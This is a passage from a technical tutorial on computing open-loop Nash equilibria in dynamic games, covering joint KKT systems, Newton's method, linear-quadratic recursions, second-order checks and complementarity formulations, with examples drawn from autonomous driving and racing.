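# Computing open-loop Nash equilibria of dynamic games: joint optimality systems and nested optimisation

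## Dynamic games and open-loop Nash equilibrium

A dynamic game models several decision makers, called players, who act on one system over time while each pursues its own goal. For example, when two cars merge into a single lane, both drivers want to keep their speed and avoid a crash, and what each should do depends on what the other does. With only one player, the model reduces to optimal control, where the player steers the system to minimise a cost. With several players, there is usually no plan that is best for everyone. The most common solution concept is then a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one per player, such that no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. Economists use dynamic games to study rival firms in a market. Much of the recent work on computing their equilibria comes from robotics, especially autonomous driving and car racing.

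Roboticists took up dynamic games because conventional planners first predict where other vehicles will go and then treat those predictions as fixed obstacles. On a crowded highway, this can leave a merging car with no path that looks safe, so it slows down and waits. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) aims to relieve this "frozen robot" problem. Solving a game produces the prediction and the plan together, because each vehicle's trajectory is a response to the others'.

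### States, controls and costs

Time runs in steps $k = 0, 1, \dots, N$, where $N$ is the horizon. The joint state $x_k$ collects whatever matters for the future of the system; for two cars, that is the position, heading and speed of both. At each step player $i$, one of $M$, picks a control $u^i_k$, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, and the dynamics carry the state forward:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad u_k = (u^1_k, \dots, u^M_k).$$

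Player $i$ pays a stage cost $l^i_k$ at every step and a terminal cost $l^i_N$ at the end:

$$J^i = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l^i_k(x_k, u^i_k) + l^i_N(x_N).$$

Zhu and Borrelli (2024), in *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach*, formulate head-to-head car racing this way. Each player's cost function depends on that player's own controls and the joint state, so rivals affect it through the state. The players' cost functions can conflict directly. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, reward a car for its own progress along the track and penalise it for its opponent's, which gives it a reason to block.

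Applying the dynamics step by step from $x_0$ eliminates the states and leaves $J^i(u^1, \dots, u^M)$, a function of the control sequences $u^i = (u^i_0, \dots, u^i_{N-1})$ alone.

### Nash equilibrium, shared constraints and local equilibrium

An open-loop strategy is a control sequence that a player fixes at the start, as a function of time only. Write $u^{-i}$ for the sequences of everyone except player $i$. An open-loop Nash equilibrium is a set of sequences $u^{1*}, \dots, u^{M*}$ such that, for every player $i$,

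$$J^i(u^{i*}, u^{-i*}) \le J^i(u^i, u^{-i*}) \quad \text{for all } u^i.$$

All players stand on the same footing here, unlike in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where a leader commits first and anticipates the follower's response.

The inequality compares $u^{i*}$ with every possible sequence, which is too generous once players share a road. Two cars may not occupy the same spot, so the choices open to one depend on what the other does. Collect all such limits in a vector inequality $C(u^1, \dots, u^M) \le 0$. Against given rivals, player $i$ may then choose only from the set $\mathcal{U}^i(u^{-i}) = \{u^i : C(u^i, u^{-i}) \le 0\}$. A generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE) is a feasible set of sequences with

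$$J^i(u^{i*}, u^{-i*}) \le J^i(u^i, u^{-i*}) \quad \text{for all } u^i \in \mathcal{U}^i(u^{-i*}).$$

Such games can easily have several equilibria. If two cars approach a gap wide enough for one, "A first" and "B first" can both be equilibria, since the car that yields cannot do better by driving into the other.

A local equilibrium satisfies the same inequality only for feasible $u^i$ in some neighbourhood of $u^{i*}$. For example, a driver who is passing on the left may be unable to improve through any small change, even though passing on the right would be better. Most of the robotics literature uses only this weaker property. *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (Armstrong, Park and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding a global GNE is intractable in general. The conditions for a local GNE, however, involve only derivatives at a single point.

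### Fixed plans and feedback rules

A feedback strategy chooses the control from the current state, $u^i_k = \pi^i_k(x_k)$, so feedback players see the whole state at every step, while open-loop players see only $x_0$. Real traffic often falls between these two cases, with each driver observing some of the others. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) derives equilibrium equations for this intermediate case.

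To find a feedback Nash equilibrium one works backwards from the end. Let $V^i_k(x)$ be what player $i$ will pay from step $k$ onwards if the state is then $x$. At the horizon $V^i_N = l^i_N$. At each earlier step, and for every state $x$, the players face a one-shot game whose equilibrium supplies the controls $\pi_k(x)$:

$$V^i_k(x) = \min_{u^i} \left\{ l^i_k(x, u^i) + V^i_{k+1}\big(f(x, u^i, \pi^{-i}_k(x))\big) \right\}.$$

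Because this holds at every state, including states that play never reaches, a feedback equilibrium is subgame perfect. If a mistake or disturbance moves the system to a different state, the strategies still form an equilibrium from there.

A game of two steps is enough to separate the two concepts. Two players push a number along a line. It starts at $x_0 = 0$ and moves by the sum of their pushes, $x_{k+1} = x_k + u^1_k + u^2_k$. Player 1 wants it to end at 0, player 2 wants it to end at 1, and both dislike effort:

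$$J^1 = \tfrac12 x_2^2 + \tfrac12\sum_k (u^1_k)^2, \qquad J^2 = \tfrac12 (x_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac12\sum_k (u^2_k)^2.$$

Begin with the last step, from some $x_1$. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives $u^1_1 = -x_2$ and $u^2_1 = 1 - x_2$. Putting these into the dynamics gives $x_2 = x_1 + 1 - 2x_2$, so $x_2 = (x_1+1)/3$, and the feedback rules are

$$u^1_1 = -\frac{x_1 + 1}{3}, \qquad u^2_1 = \frac{2 - x_1}{3}.$$

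The remaining costs are $V^1_1 = (x_1+1)^2/9$ and $V^2_1 = (x_1-2)^2/9$. At the first step, each player adds $\tfrac12(u^i_0)^2$ to its own $V^i_1$ and minimises the sum, which gives $u^1_0 = -2(x_1+1)/9$ and $u^2_0 = 2(2-x_1)/9$. These two controls must add up to $x_1$, so $9x_1 = 2 - 4x_1$. Therefore $x_1 = 2/13$ and $x_2 = 5/13 \approx 0.385$.

The open-loop equilibrium of the same game ends at $x_2 = 2/5$. Both versions are deterministic with complete information, and the gap comes from the rule $u^2_1 = (2 - x_1)/3$. If player 1 pushes the number down by one unit at the first step, player 2 will push it back up by a third of a unit at the second. An early push by player 1 therefore has only two thirds of the effect of a late one, which is exactly the ratio of $u^1_0 = -10/39$ to $u^1_1 = -15/39$ in the solution. The same holds for player 2. In the open-loop game the rival's second push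 is already fixed, so early and late pushes have the same effect and each player spreads its effort evenly.

*On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr and Ho, 1968) explains why open-loop and feedback equilibria can differ in continuous time. When rivals use feedback strategies, a player must account for how their controls respond to changes in the state, which adds a term to the player's optimality conditions. The term vanishes when there is only one player or when two players have exactly opposite costs. Otherwise, the outcomes should be expected to differ, and neither kind of equilibrium is always better for the players. In the pushing game, both players have lower costs under feedback, at about 0.18 and 0.46, than under open-loop plans, at about 0.24 and 0.54. In Starr and Ho's two-stage example, each player has a cost of 4 under feedback, but their costs are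 3 and 2 if they commit in advance.

*On open-loop and closed-loop nash strategies* (Sandell, 1974) showed that in deterministic games every open-loop Nash equilibrium is also a closed-loop one. This is possible because a closed-loop strategy need not depend on the state. If the other players follow fixed sequences, a player can compute every future state in advance, so observing the state brings no gain and the open-loop plans remain in equilibrium. They are not subgame perfect, however, because after an unexpected disturbance to the state the original sequences would no longer be any player's best choice.

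How much the distinction matters depends on the setting. In games with very many small players, a single deviation may provoke hardly any reaction, and Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, examine when this is true. At the other extreme, with two players, Rowold and colleagues simulated a racing car at 30 m/s trying to hold off an opponent that approached at up to 40 m/s. The opponent used a simple prediction of the leader's path and put ten times the leader's weight on avoiding a collision. Over 260 runs, it took an average of 10.9 seconds to pass a leader using open-loop equilibria and 14.4 seconds to pass one using feedback equilibria. The feedback leader blocked harder, which led to collisions in 6.7% of runs, against 0.4% for the open-loop leader. The simulations covered only a straight section of track, and Rowold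 and colleagues declined to recommend either concept for racing in general.

### Re-solving at every time step

Open-loop equilibria are computed mostly because they need less computation than feedback equilibria, even if feedback equilibria better describe opponents who react to what they observe. In general, the backward recursion for a feedback equilibrium needs $V^i_k$ at every state, although it reduces to matrix equations in unconstrained games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Rowold and colleagues describe each car by six numbers, so two cars have a twelve-dimensional state, and a grid with only ten points per dimension would have $10^{12}$ points. With limits on states and controls added, Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, call the feedback equilibrium intractable.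 An open-loop equilibrium requires only one trajectory from one initial state. Sometimes it also suits the situation being modelled. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, note that commitment in advance suits players who cannot see each other, or who do not think about what they will learn later.

Robots rarely execute an open-loop plan to the end, though. They compute an equilibrium over the next $N$ steps, apply the first control, observe the new state and solve again with the window moved forward. This receding-horizon scheme is the game version of model predictive control, the standard method of controlling one system by repeated optimisation. Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran it at more than 60 Hz in simulated highway merging. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*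 (2026) tested it on hardware, with four small cars racing on a tight track. Computing a 20-step equilibrium typically took under 130 milliseconds, and a faster controller on each car followed the result. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) therefore seems to overstate the difficulty in claiming that the computation needed to find equilibria currently rules out real-time feedback control, at least for local equilibria among a few vehicles.

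Re-solving makes the controls depend on the current state, but it does not turn them into a feedback equilibrium. In the pushing game, the open-loop plans lead to $x_1 = 1/5$. Solving the remaining one-step game from there gives $x_2 = (1/5 + 1)/3 = 2/5$, the same end point as before, whereas the feedback equilibrium ends at $5/13$. If a gust moves $x_1$ to $1/2$, the old plans would end at $0.7$ and the new ones at $0.5$. Re-solving therefore corrects for disturbances, but at the first step each player still chose as if its rival would never respond. Varga and colleagues try to bring the re-solved controls closer to the feedback equilibrium by adjusting the horizon and terminal costs of the repeated games, and for unconstrained games they bound the remaining difference.

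In ordinary model predictive control, the designer chooses a single cost and proves stability by showing that its optimal value falls from step to step. A game has one cost per player and usually no common measure that falls in this way. Tatarenko and Bemporad (2026) stress in *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* that players can destabilise each other even when each one's own dynamics are stable. At each step, they replace the equilibrium controls with the closest feasible ones that bring the state nearer to rest by a set factor. Their proof covers stable linear systems with quadratic costs, so it does not apply to racing cars.

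### Optimality conditions for one player, and Newton's method

Fix the plans of all the other players, and player $i$ has an ordinary constrained optimisation problem. Let $z$ hold its controls together with the states. The problem is to minimise $J(z)$ subject to $D(z) = 0$ and $C(z) \le 0$, where $D$ stacks the dynamics in the form $f(x_k, u_k) - x_{k+1}$. The Lagrangian adds the constraints to the cost, each with a multiplier:

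$$\mathcal{L}(z, \mu, \lambda) = J(z) + \mu^\top D(z) + \lambda^\top C(z).$$

The multipliers $\mu$ on the dynamics are the costates. Each one measures how fast the player's best achievable cost would change if something nudged the state at that step. At a minimum, provided that the gradients of the constraints holding with equality are linearly independent, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions hold:

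$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = 0, \quad D(z) = 0, \quad C(z) \le 0, \quad \lambda \ge 0, \quad \lambda_j C_j(z) = 0 \text{ for each } j.$$

The last condition, complementary slackness, requires each constraint either to hold with equality or to have a zero multiplier, in which case the constraint does not affect the solution locally.

In the final step of the pushing game, starting from $x_1 = 0$ with player 1 idle, player 2 minimises $\tfrac12(x_2-1)^2 + \tfrac12u^2$ subject to $x_2 = u$ and a limit $u \le b$. With multipliers $\mu$ for the dynamics and $\lambda$ for the limit, the KKT conditions include $u + \mu + \lambda = 0$ and $x_2 - 1 - \mu = 0$. If $b = 1$, the solution is $u = 1/2$ with $\mu = -1/2$ and $\lambda = 0$, so the limit does not bind. If $b = 1/4$, the limit binds at $u = 1/4$, and $\lambda = 1/2$ is the rate at which the player's cost would fall as $b$ increased.

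These conditions are also sufficient for convex problems. With nonlinear dynamics, a point that satisfies them may not be a minimum, so one has to test the curvature of the Lagrangian in the directions that the constraints allow.

Without inequalities the KKT conditions are a system of equations $F(y) = 0$ in the unknowns $y = (z, \mu)$, and Newton's method is the standard tool for solving it. At the current guess, replace $F$ by its linear approximation and solve for the step $\delta$ that makes the approximation zero:

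$$\nabla F(y)\,\delta = -F(y), \qquad y \leftarrow y + \delta.$$

In the example with the limit removed, $F$ is already linear, so one step from $(u, x_2, \mu) = (0,0,0)$ gives the exact answer, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. For nonlinear $F$ the method has to repeat the step, and convergence can depend on the starting point. Applied to $\arctan y = 0$, the method goes from $y = 1$ to $-0.57$, $0.12$ and $-0.001$, converging rapidly to zero. From $y = 1.5$ it goes to $-1.69$, $2.32$ and $-5.11$, and diverges.

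These tools give two ways to compute an open-loop equilibrium. One is to solve all the players' KKT conditions together, as a single system in every state, control and multiplier. The other is to solve each player's whole problem in turn, holding the other players' current plans fixed, and to repeat this until no plan changes.

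## One system from all players' optimality conditions

To put every player's conditions into one system, write a separate Lagrangian for each player. It combines that player's own cost with the dynamics that all of them face:

$$\mathcal{L}^i = J^i(x,u^i) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} (\mu^i_{k+1})^\top \big(f(x_k,u_k) - x_{k+1}\big).$$

Here $\mu^i_{k+1}$ is player $i$'s costate for the step that produces $x_{k+1}$. Player $i$ takes the rivals' controls as given. Its own unknowns are its controls and also the states, because its controls help to determine where the system goes. Setting the gradient in those unknowns to zero gives

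$$\nabla_{u^i_k} l^i_k + \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u^i_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\! \mu^i_{k+1} = 0, \qquad \mu^i_k = \nabla_{x_k} l^i_k + \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{\!\top}\! \mu^i_{k+1}, \qquad \mu^i_N = \nabla l^i_N(x_N).$$

The control equation on the left balances the direct cost of a small increase in control against its effect on the next state, weighted by the costate. The costate equations run backwards in time from the terminal cost.

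The joint KKT system collects these equations for all players and adds the dynamics once:

$$F(y) = \begin{bmatrix} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}^1 \\ \nabla_{u^1}\mathcal{L}^1 \\ \vdots \\ \nabla_x \mathcal{L}^M \\ \nabla_{u^M}\mathcal{L}^M \\ D(x,u) \end{bmatrix} = 0, \qquad y = (x, u^1, \dots, u^M, \mu^1, \dots, \mu^M).$$

The joint system has as many equations as unknowns. Le Cleac'h et al. and Peters et al. both start from it, and inequality constraints add multipliers and sign conditions. The system contains no derivative of $\mathcal{L}^i$ with respect to a rival's controls, because setting that derivative to zero would let player $i$ choose its rival's plan.

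In the two-step pushing game, the unknowns are two states, four controls and four costates. The ten equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{player 1:} && u^1_0 + \mu^1_1 = 0, \quad u^1_1 + \mu^1_2 = 0, \quad \mu^1_2 - \mu^1_1 = 0, \quad x_2 - \mu^1_2 = 0,\\
&\text{player 2:} && u^2_0 + \mu^2_1 = 0, \quad u^2_1 + \mu^2_2 = 0, \quad \mu^2_2 - \mu^2_1 = 0, \quad x_2 - 1 - \mu^2_2 = 0,\\
&\text{dynamics:} && u^1_0 + u^2_0 - x_1 = 0, \quad x_1 + u^1_1 + u^2_1 - x_2 = 0.
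\end{aligned}
$$

Player 1's costates both equal $x_2$ and player 2's both equal $x_2 - 1$, so at each step player 1's control is $-x_2$ and player 2's is $1 - x_2$. Summing the four controls gives $x_2 = 2 - 4x_2$, so $x_2 = 2/5$. The costates are then $2/5$ for player 1 and $-3/5$ for player 2, the controls are $-2/5$ and $3/5$ at each step, and $x_1 = 1/5$.

The players share the dynamics, but they cannot share one set of multipliers, because the same change in the number affects their costs differently. Raising the number by a small amount $\varepsilon$ would raise player 1's best achievable cost by $\tfrac25\varepsilon$ and lower player 2's by $\tfrac35\varepsilon$. A common costate would have to equal both $x_2$ and $x_2 - 1$, so the system would have no solution.

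The system is smaller when each player's controls affect only that player's own part of the state, as with separate cars. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* therefore gives each player costates only for its own car's motion. Costates for the other cars' motion would not affect the solution, because player $i$'s steering and braking enter only its own car's equations.

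### Why the joint Jacobian is not symmetric

With one player, the derivative matrix of the KKT equations is symmetric, because every row comes from the same Lagrangian and the order of differentiation does not matter. In a game, the rows come from different Lagrangians. This is easiest to see in a game without dynamics, where two players choose $u^1$ and $u^2$ once:

$$F = \begin{bmatrix} \nabla_{u^1} J^1 \\ \nabla_{u^2} J^2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \nabla F = \begin{bmatrix} \nabla^2_{u^1u^1} J^1 & \nabla^2_{u^1u^2} J^1 \\ \nabla^2_{u^2u^1} J^2 & \nabla^2_{u^2u^2} J^2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

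The upper right block measures how player 2's choice shifts player 1's marginal cost, and the lower left block measures the reverse effect. Nothing forces the two to match. Suppose that two walkers choose positions on a path. Walker 1 wants to be level with walker 2, and walker 2 wants to stand at $c\,u^1 + d$:

$$J^1 = \tfrac12 (u^1 - u^2)^2, \qquad J^2 = \tfrac12 (u^2 - c\,u^1 - d)^2, \qquad \nabla F = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -c & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

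The matrix is symmetric only if $c = 1$.

Minimising the sum of the players' costs is a different problem from finding an equilibrium, although it would provide the symmetric second derivatives that an optimiser for a single function works with. The derivative of $J^1 + J^2$ in $u^1$ contains $\nabla_{u^1} J^2$, so player 1's choice also takes player 2's cost into account. In the pushing game, minimising the sum gives $u = 1/9$ for all four pushes and $x_2 = 4/9$, so player 1 pushes the number away from its own target. Both players are better off than at the equilibrium, with costs of $1/9$ and $1/6$ instead of $0.24$ and $0.54$. But player 1 would not keep to this plan, because if player 2 kept pushing by $1/9$, player 1 could switch to $-2/27$ at each step and cut its cost from $0.111$ to $0.008$.

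The pushing game shows this even though it is a special case. Once the states are eliminated using the dynamics, its $4 \times 4$ matrix of second derivatives is symmetric, because both players put the same weight on the end point. The game is therefore a potential game, which means that a single function changes by the same amount as a player's cost whenever that player alone deviates. That function is not the sum of the players' costs.

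Economists treat the two problems as separate solution concepts. *A Numerical Toolbox to Solve N-Player Affine LQ Open-Loop Differential Games* (Michalak, Engwerda and Plasmans, 2011) presents software that computes both noncooperative Nash equilibria and cooperative Pareto solutions, which no player can improve on without harming another. Zhu and Borrelli also keep the players' costs separate, which lets them model direct competition. Their solver replaces the asymmetric matrix with a symmetric approximation to compute each step, but it still seeks a solution to the game's optimality conditions.

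### Linear-quadratic games

If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, $F$ is linear in all the unknowns, so a single Newton step from any starting point solves the system exactly, provided that the joint Jacobian is invertible. Rowold (2023) points out in *A Preview of Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories in Racing Scenarios* that an open-loop game is in effect a static game in which each player picks an entire control sequence in one move. All the existence and uniqueness behaviour of linear-quadratic games therefore appears in examples as small as the two walkers.

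Their conditions are $u^1 = u^2$ and $u^2 = c\,u^1 + d$, and the determinant of the matrix is $1 - c$. There are three possible outcomes:

- **One equilibrium.** With $c = 1/2$ and $d = 1$, walker 2 wants to stand halfway between walker 1 and a bench at position 2. Both end up at the bench.
- **None.** With $c = 1$ and $d = 1$, walker 2 wants to be one metre ahead while walker 1 wants to be level. No pair of positions satisfies both.
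- **An affine family.** With $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, both want to be level, and every pair with $u^1 = u^2$ is an equilibrium.

Each walker's own problem is the same simple parabola in all three cases, so the trouble comes from combining the problems. Le Cleac'h and colleagues sketch a proof that these three outcomes are the only ones possible in discrete time. For continuous time, they credit the analysis to Eisele (1982), in *Nonexistence and nonuniqueness of open-loop equilibria in linear-quadratic differential games*. When there is a family of equilibria, the joint Jacobian is singular and the plain Newton step is undefined. Le Cleac'h and colleagues add regularisation that penalises large steps, and their solver then converges to the equilibrium nearest the initial guess, so that guess determines which equilibrium a robot acts on.

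For long horizons, the time structure offers a cheaper route than solving the whole linear system at once. Let the dynamics be $x_{k+1} = A x_k + \sum_j B^j u^j_k$, and let $Q^i$ and $R^i$ be the matrices of player $i$'s quadratic costs on states and on its own controls. The costate at the horizon is a linear function of the last state plus a constant, and substituting backwards shows that the same form holds at every step:

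$$\mu^i_k = M^i_k x_k + m^i_k.$$

The matrices follow from a recursion of the Riccati type, which starts at $M^i_N = Q^i_N$ and works back to the first step:

$$\Lambda_k = I + \sum_j B^j (R^j)^{-1} (B^j)^\top M^j_{k+1}, \qquad M^i_k = Q^i + A^\top M^i_{k+1} \Lambda_k^{-1} A.$$

A similar recursion gives the vectors $m^i_k$. Each step involves one matrix $\Lambda_k$ whose dimension is that of the state, so the work grows linearly with the horizon. Peters and colleagues note that this gives the same answer as one Newton step on the joint system.

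In the pushing game, the last step requires $x_2 = x_1 - \mu^1_2 - \mu^2_2 = x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, so $x_2 = (x_1+1)/3$. The costates one step earlier are then $\mu^1_1 = (x_1+1)/3$ and $\mu^2_1 = (x_1-2)/3$. Substituting these into the first step gives $x_1 = 1/5$, and hence $x_2 = 2/5$ again. The feedback recursion differs in the costate step, where player 1's marginal cost of a higher $x_1$ is only two thirds of the open-loop costate because it accounts for player 2's later reaction. In matrix form, the feedback recursion replaces $A$ by $A - \sum_j B^j K^j$, where $K^j$ describes how player $j$ responds to the state.

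Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, proves that the game has exactly one open-loop equilibrium if every $Q^i$ is positive semidefinite, every $R^i$ is positive definite and every $\Lambda_k$ is invertible. These conditions are not necessary. Engwerda and Weeren, in *The open-loop Nash equilibrium in LQ-games revisited*, found that in the continuous-time version the Riccati equations may have no solution even when an open-loop equilibrium exists. In their analysis, uniqueness depends on whether a different matrix is invertible.

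The same thing can happen in two discrete steps. Three players push a number from $x_0 = 1$, and each has the cost $-\tfrac16 x_2^2 + \tfrac12\sum_k (u^i_k)^2$, so each wants the number to end far from zero. Their joint conditions give $u^i_k = x_2/3$ at both steps. Hence $x_2 = 1 + 2x_2$, and the only solution is $x_2 = -1$, with every player pushing by $-1/3$ twice. Each player's cost is strictly convex in its own two pushes, so this is an equilibrium. But the recursion breaks down at the last step, because $M^i_2 = -1/3$ for all three players and $\Lambda_1 = 1 - 1 = 0$. The recursion tries to solve that step from every possible $x_1$, but the equation $x_2 = x_1 + x_2$ has a solution only if $x_1 = 0$. The equilibrium path does pass through $x_1 = 0$, and a solver that factorises the whole joint system would find it, unlike one that relies on the recursion.

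### Keeping the states or eliminating them

There are two common ways to write the joint system. One keeps states and costates as unknowns, as in the ten equations above. The other rolls out the dynamics from $x_0$, so that each cost depends on the controls alone, and solves

$$\begin{bmatrix} \nabla_{u^1} J^1(u) \\ \vdots \\ \nabla_{u^M} J^M(u) \end{bmatrix} = 0.$$

Di and Lamperski (2019) use this form in *Newton's Method and Differential Dynamic Programming for Unconstrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, and Zhu and Borrelli use it with constraints. To evaluate $\nabla_{u^i} J^i$, one can simulate the dynamics forwards and then run player $i$'s costate equation backwards along the resulting trajectory. This still computes the costates, but as intermediate quantities that are exact for the current controls rather than as unknowns that the solver adjusts. Both versions have the same solutions.

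The two versions differ in the linear algebra. Eliminating the states from the pushing game leaves four equations in four controls, and all 16 entries of the matrix are nonzero because every push affects the end point and so every player's marginal cost. In the ten-equation version, only 23 of the matrix's 100 entries are nonzero, since each equation links only neighbouring time steps. As the horizon $N$ grows, the number of nonzero entries grows in proportion to $N$ in the sparse matrix and to $N^2$ in the dense one, which takes work of order $N^3$ to factorise. Di and Lamperski attribute the poor fit of general-purpose static-game methods to dynamic games to this cubic growth. Le Cleac'h and colleagues keep the states and exploit the sparsity with a back-substitution scheme similar to the Riccati recursion.

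Di and Lamperski eliminate the states but propose to recover the time structure with a backward recursion on value functions. That recursion solves for feedback strategies, so it cannot replace the Newton step for the open-loop problem. In the pushing game, it would end at $5/13$ instead of $2/5$.

With nonlinear dynamics, the choice also affects the solver's iterates. If the states are eliminated, every iterate is a trajectory the system could follow, but a small change in an early control can alter the rest of it. If the states are unknowns, only the converged solution has to obey the dynamics. The solver can then start from a rough guess at the trajectory, but it also needs initial values for the costates. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that setting the costates to zero and simulating the cars with no control input was usually a good enough start.

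### What a root proves

A root of $F$ satisfies every player's first-order conditions. If each player's problem is convex, the root is an equilibrium. Otherwise, it could be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point for any of the players.

Take a single step from $x_0 = 0$, so that $x_1 = u^1 + u^2$. Player 1 wants to stay near zero, and player 2 wants to get away from it:

$$J^1 = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 (u^1)^2, \qquad J^2 = -\tfrac32 x_1^2 + \tfrac12 (u^2)^2.$$

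The conditions are $2u^1 + u^2 = 0$ and $-3u^1 - 2u^2 = 0$. The matrix has determinant $-1$, so the only root is $u^1 = u^2 = 0$, and Newton's method reaches it in one step from anywhere. But if player 1 stays at zero, a push of size $u$ changes player 2's cost by $-\tfrac32u^2 + \tfrac12u^2 = -u^2$. Pushing in either direction lowers its cost, so zero is player 2's worst choice. The game has no equilibrium, because player 2 can always lower its cost by pushing harder. Something similar can happen on a road if a car is heading for the exact centre of a slower one and pays a smooth penalty for closeness. By symmetry the penalty has no sideways slope, so driving straight on can satisfy the first-order conditions even when swerving to either side would be better.

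The remedy is to check the curvature for each player separately. With the states eliminated, the matrix $\nabla^2_{u^iu^i} J^i$ must be positive definite for every $i$, which is the condition that Di and Lamperski use for a strict local equilibrium. With the states kept, let $z^i$ collect player $i$'s controls and states, let $H^i$ be the second derivative of $\mathcal{L}^i$ in $z^i$, and let $A^i$ be the Jacobian of the dynamics in $z^i$. The check is then

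$$p^\top H^i p > 0 \quad \text{for every } p \neq 0 \text{ with } A^i p = 0.$$

The check applies only to directions that satisfy the dynamics, because player $i$ cannot move the states in any other way. Invertibility of the joint Jacobian is a separate condition. In the game just described, the Jacobian is invertible but the check fails, while for two walkers who both want to be level with each other, the check succeeds but the Jacobian is singular.

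In linear-quadratic games, a backward recursion can perform the check. Mohapatra and Reddy (2023), in *Generalized open-loop Nash equilibria in linear-quadratic difference games*, treat a solution of the joint conditions as only a candidate equilibrium, so a game with just one candidate has at most one equilibrium. To test a candidate, they complete the square in each player's cost. Without constraints, the cost becomes a term that the player cannot influence plus a sum of squares in its controls, weighted by matrices $Y^i_k$ from an ordinary single-player Riccati recursion. If all the weights are positive definite, the player's problem is strictly convex. In the game with three players pushing away from zero, the weights are $2/3$ at the last step and $1/2$ at the first, which confirms the equilibrium that the joint recursion missed.

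For nonlinear games, *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* uses a test that avoids constructing the permitted directions $p$. For each player, it forms the matrix

$$K^i = \begin{bmatrix} H^i & (A^i)^\top \\ A^i & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $z^i$ has $d$ entries and $A^i$ has $t$ linearly independent rows, the curvature condition holds exactly when $K^i$ has $d$ positive eigenvalues, $t$ negative ones and no zeros. The solver can obtain these counts from the signs of the pivots in a sparse factorisation, without computing any eigenvalues. In the one-step example, $z^2 = (u^2, x_1)$, so $d = 2$ and $t = 1$. For player 2,

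$$K^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -3 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

has one positive and two negative eigenvalues, and the test fails. Changing the $-3$ to $1$ gives player 1's matrix, which has two positive eigenvalues and one negative, as required.

The problem also occurs outside toy games, in simulations of two to eight cars merging on a highway or crossing an uncontrolled intersection. In 100 randomised trials per setting, a Newton solver without a safeguard often converged to points that failed the test, and did so more often as the number of cars grew. Solvers that stop when the first-order residual is small would report such points as solutions. Le Cleac'h and colleagues, for example, used only thresholds on the residual and on constraint violations when they counted 99.5% of 1,000 simulated merges as solved.

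A point that fails the test may still be an equilibrium. The cost $u^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the test would reject a correct solution there, just as it would correctly reject the maximum of $-u^4$. Passing the test shows only that a point is a local equilibrium.

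## Inequality constraints, complementarity and shared multipliers

The joint KKT system contains only equations as long as nothing limits the controls or the states. In a driving game, however, steering and braking have limits, and cars must keep their distance. Each limit adds an inequality $C^i_j(x,u) \le 0$ to player $i$'s problem, together with a multiplier $\lambda^i_j \ge 0$ that can be positive only if the limit binds. The player's Lagrangian becomes

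$$\mathcal{L}^i = J^i + (\mu^i)^\top D + (\lambda^i)^\top C^i.$$

A limit on the state at step $k$, such as a minimum distance between cars, adds the term $(\partial C^i/\partial x_k)^\top \lambda^i$ to the costate equation for that step. The backward recursion carries the term's effect to all earlier steps, so in the solution a car brakes well before the gap becomes too small.

### Mixed complementarity problems

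The standard form for a mixture of equations and inequalities of this kind is the mixed complementarity problem (MCP). Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl*, defines it by a map $F$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$ and a lower and an upper bound for each unknown, either of which may be infinite. A solution is a vector $y$ within the bounds $\underline{y} \le y \le \overline{y}$ such that, for every coordinate $j$,

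$$
\begin{aligned}
\underline{y}_j < y_j < \overline{y}_j &\;\Rightarrow\; F_j(y) = 0,\\
y_j = \underline{y}_j &\;\Rightarrow\; F_j(y) \ge 0,\\
y_j = \overline{y}_j &\;\Rightarrow\; F_j(y) \le 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The signs make sense if $F_j$ is the slope of a cost being minimised. Between the bounds the slope must be zero. At the lower bound the cost may rise with $y_j$, because $y_j$ cannot go any lower, and at the upper bound it may fall with $y_j$, because $y_j$ cannot go any higher. A coordinate without bounds gives the equation $F_j = 0$. A coordinate with bounds $0$ and $\infty$ gives complementary slackness, so $y_j$ and $F_j$ are both nonnegative and at least one of them is zero.

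In the last step of the pushing game, with player 1 idle and player 2's push limited to $u \le b$, the MCP has one unknown, with $F(u) = 2u - 1$ and upper bound $b$. At the binding limit $b = 1/4$, $F = -1/2$, and $-F$ is the multiplier found earlier. If $b = 1/2$, the push equals its bound but $F$ is zero, so the limit has no effect on the player's choice. The definition permits this because its implications run in one direction only.

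To convert a whole game, pair each block of unknowns with a block of $F$:

| Unknowns | Bounds | Matching entries of $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| controls $u^i$ of each player | none | $\nabla_{u^i}\mathcal{L}^i$ |
| costates $\mu^i$ of each player | none | $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}^i$ |
| states $x$ | none | $D(x,u)$ |
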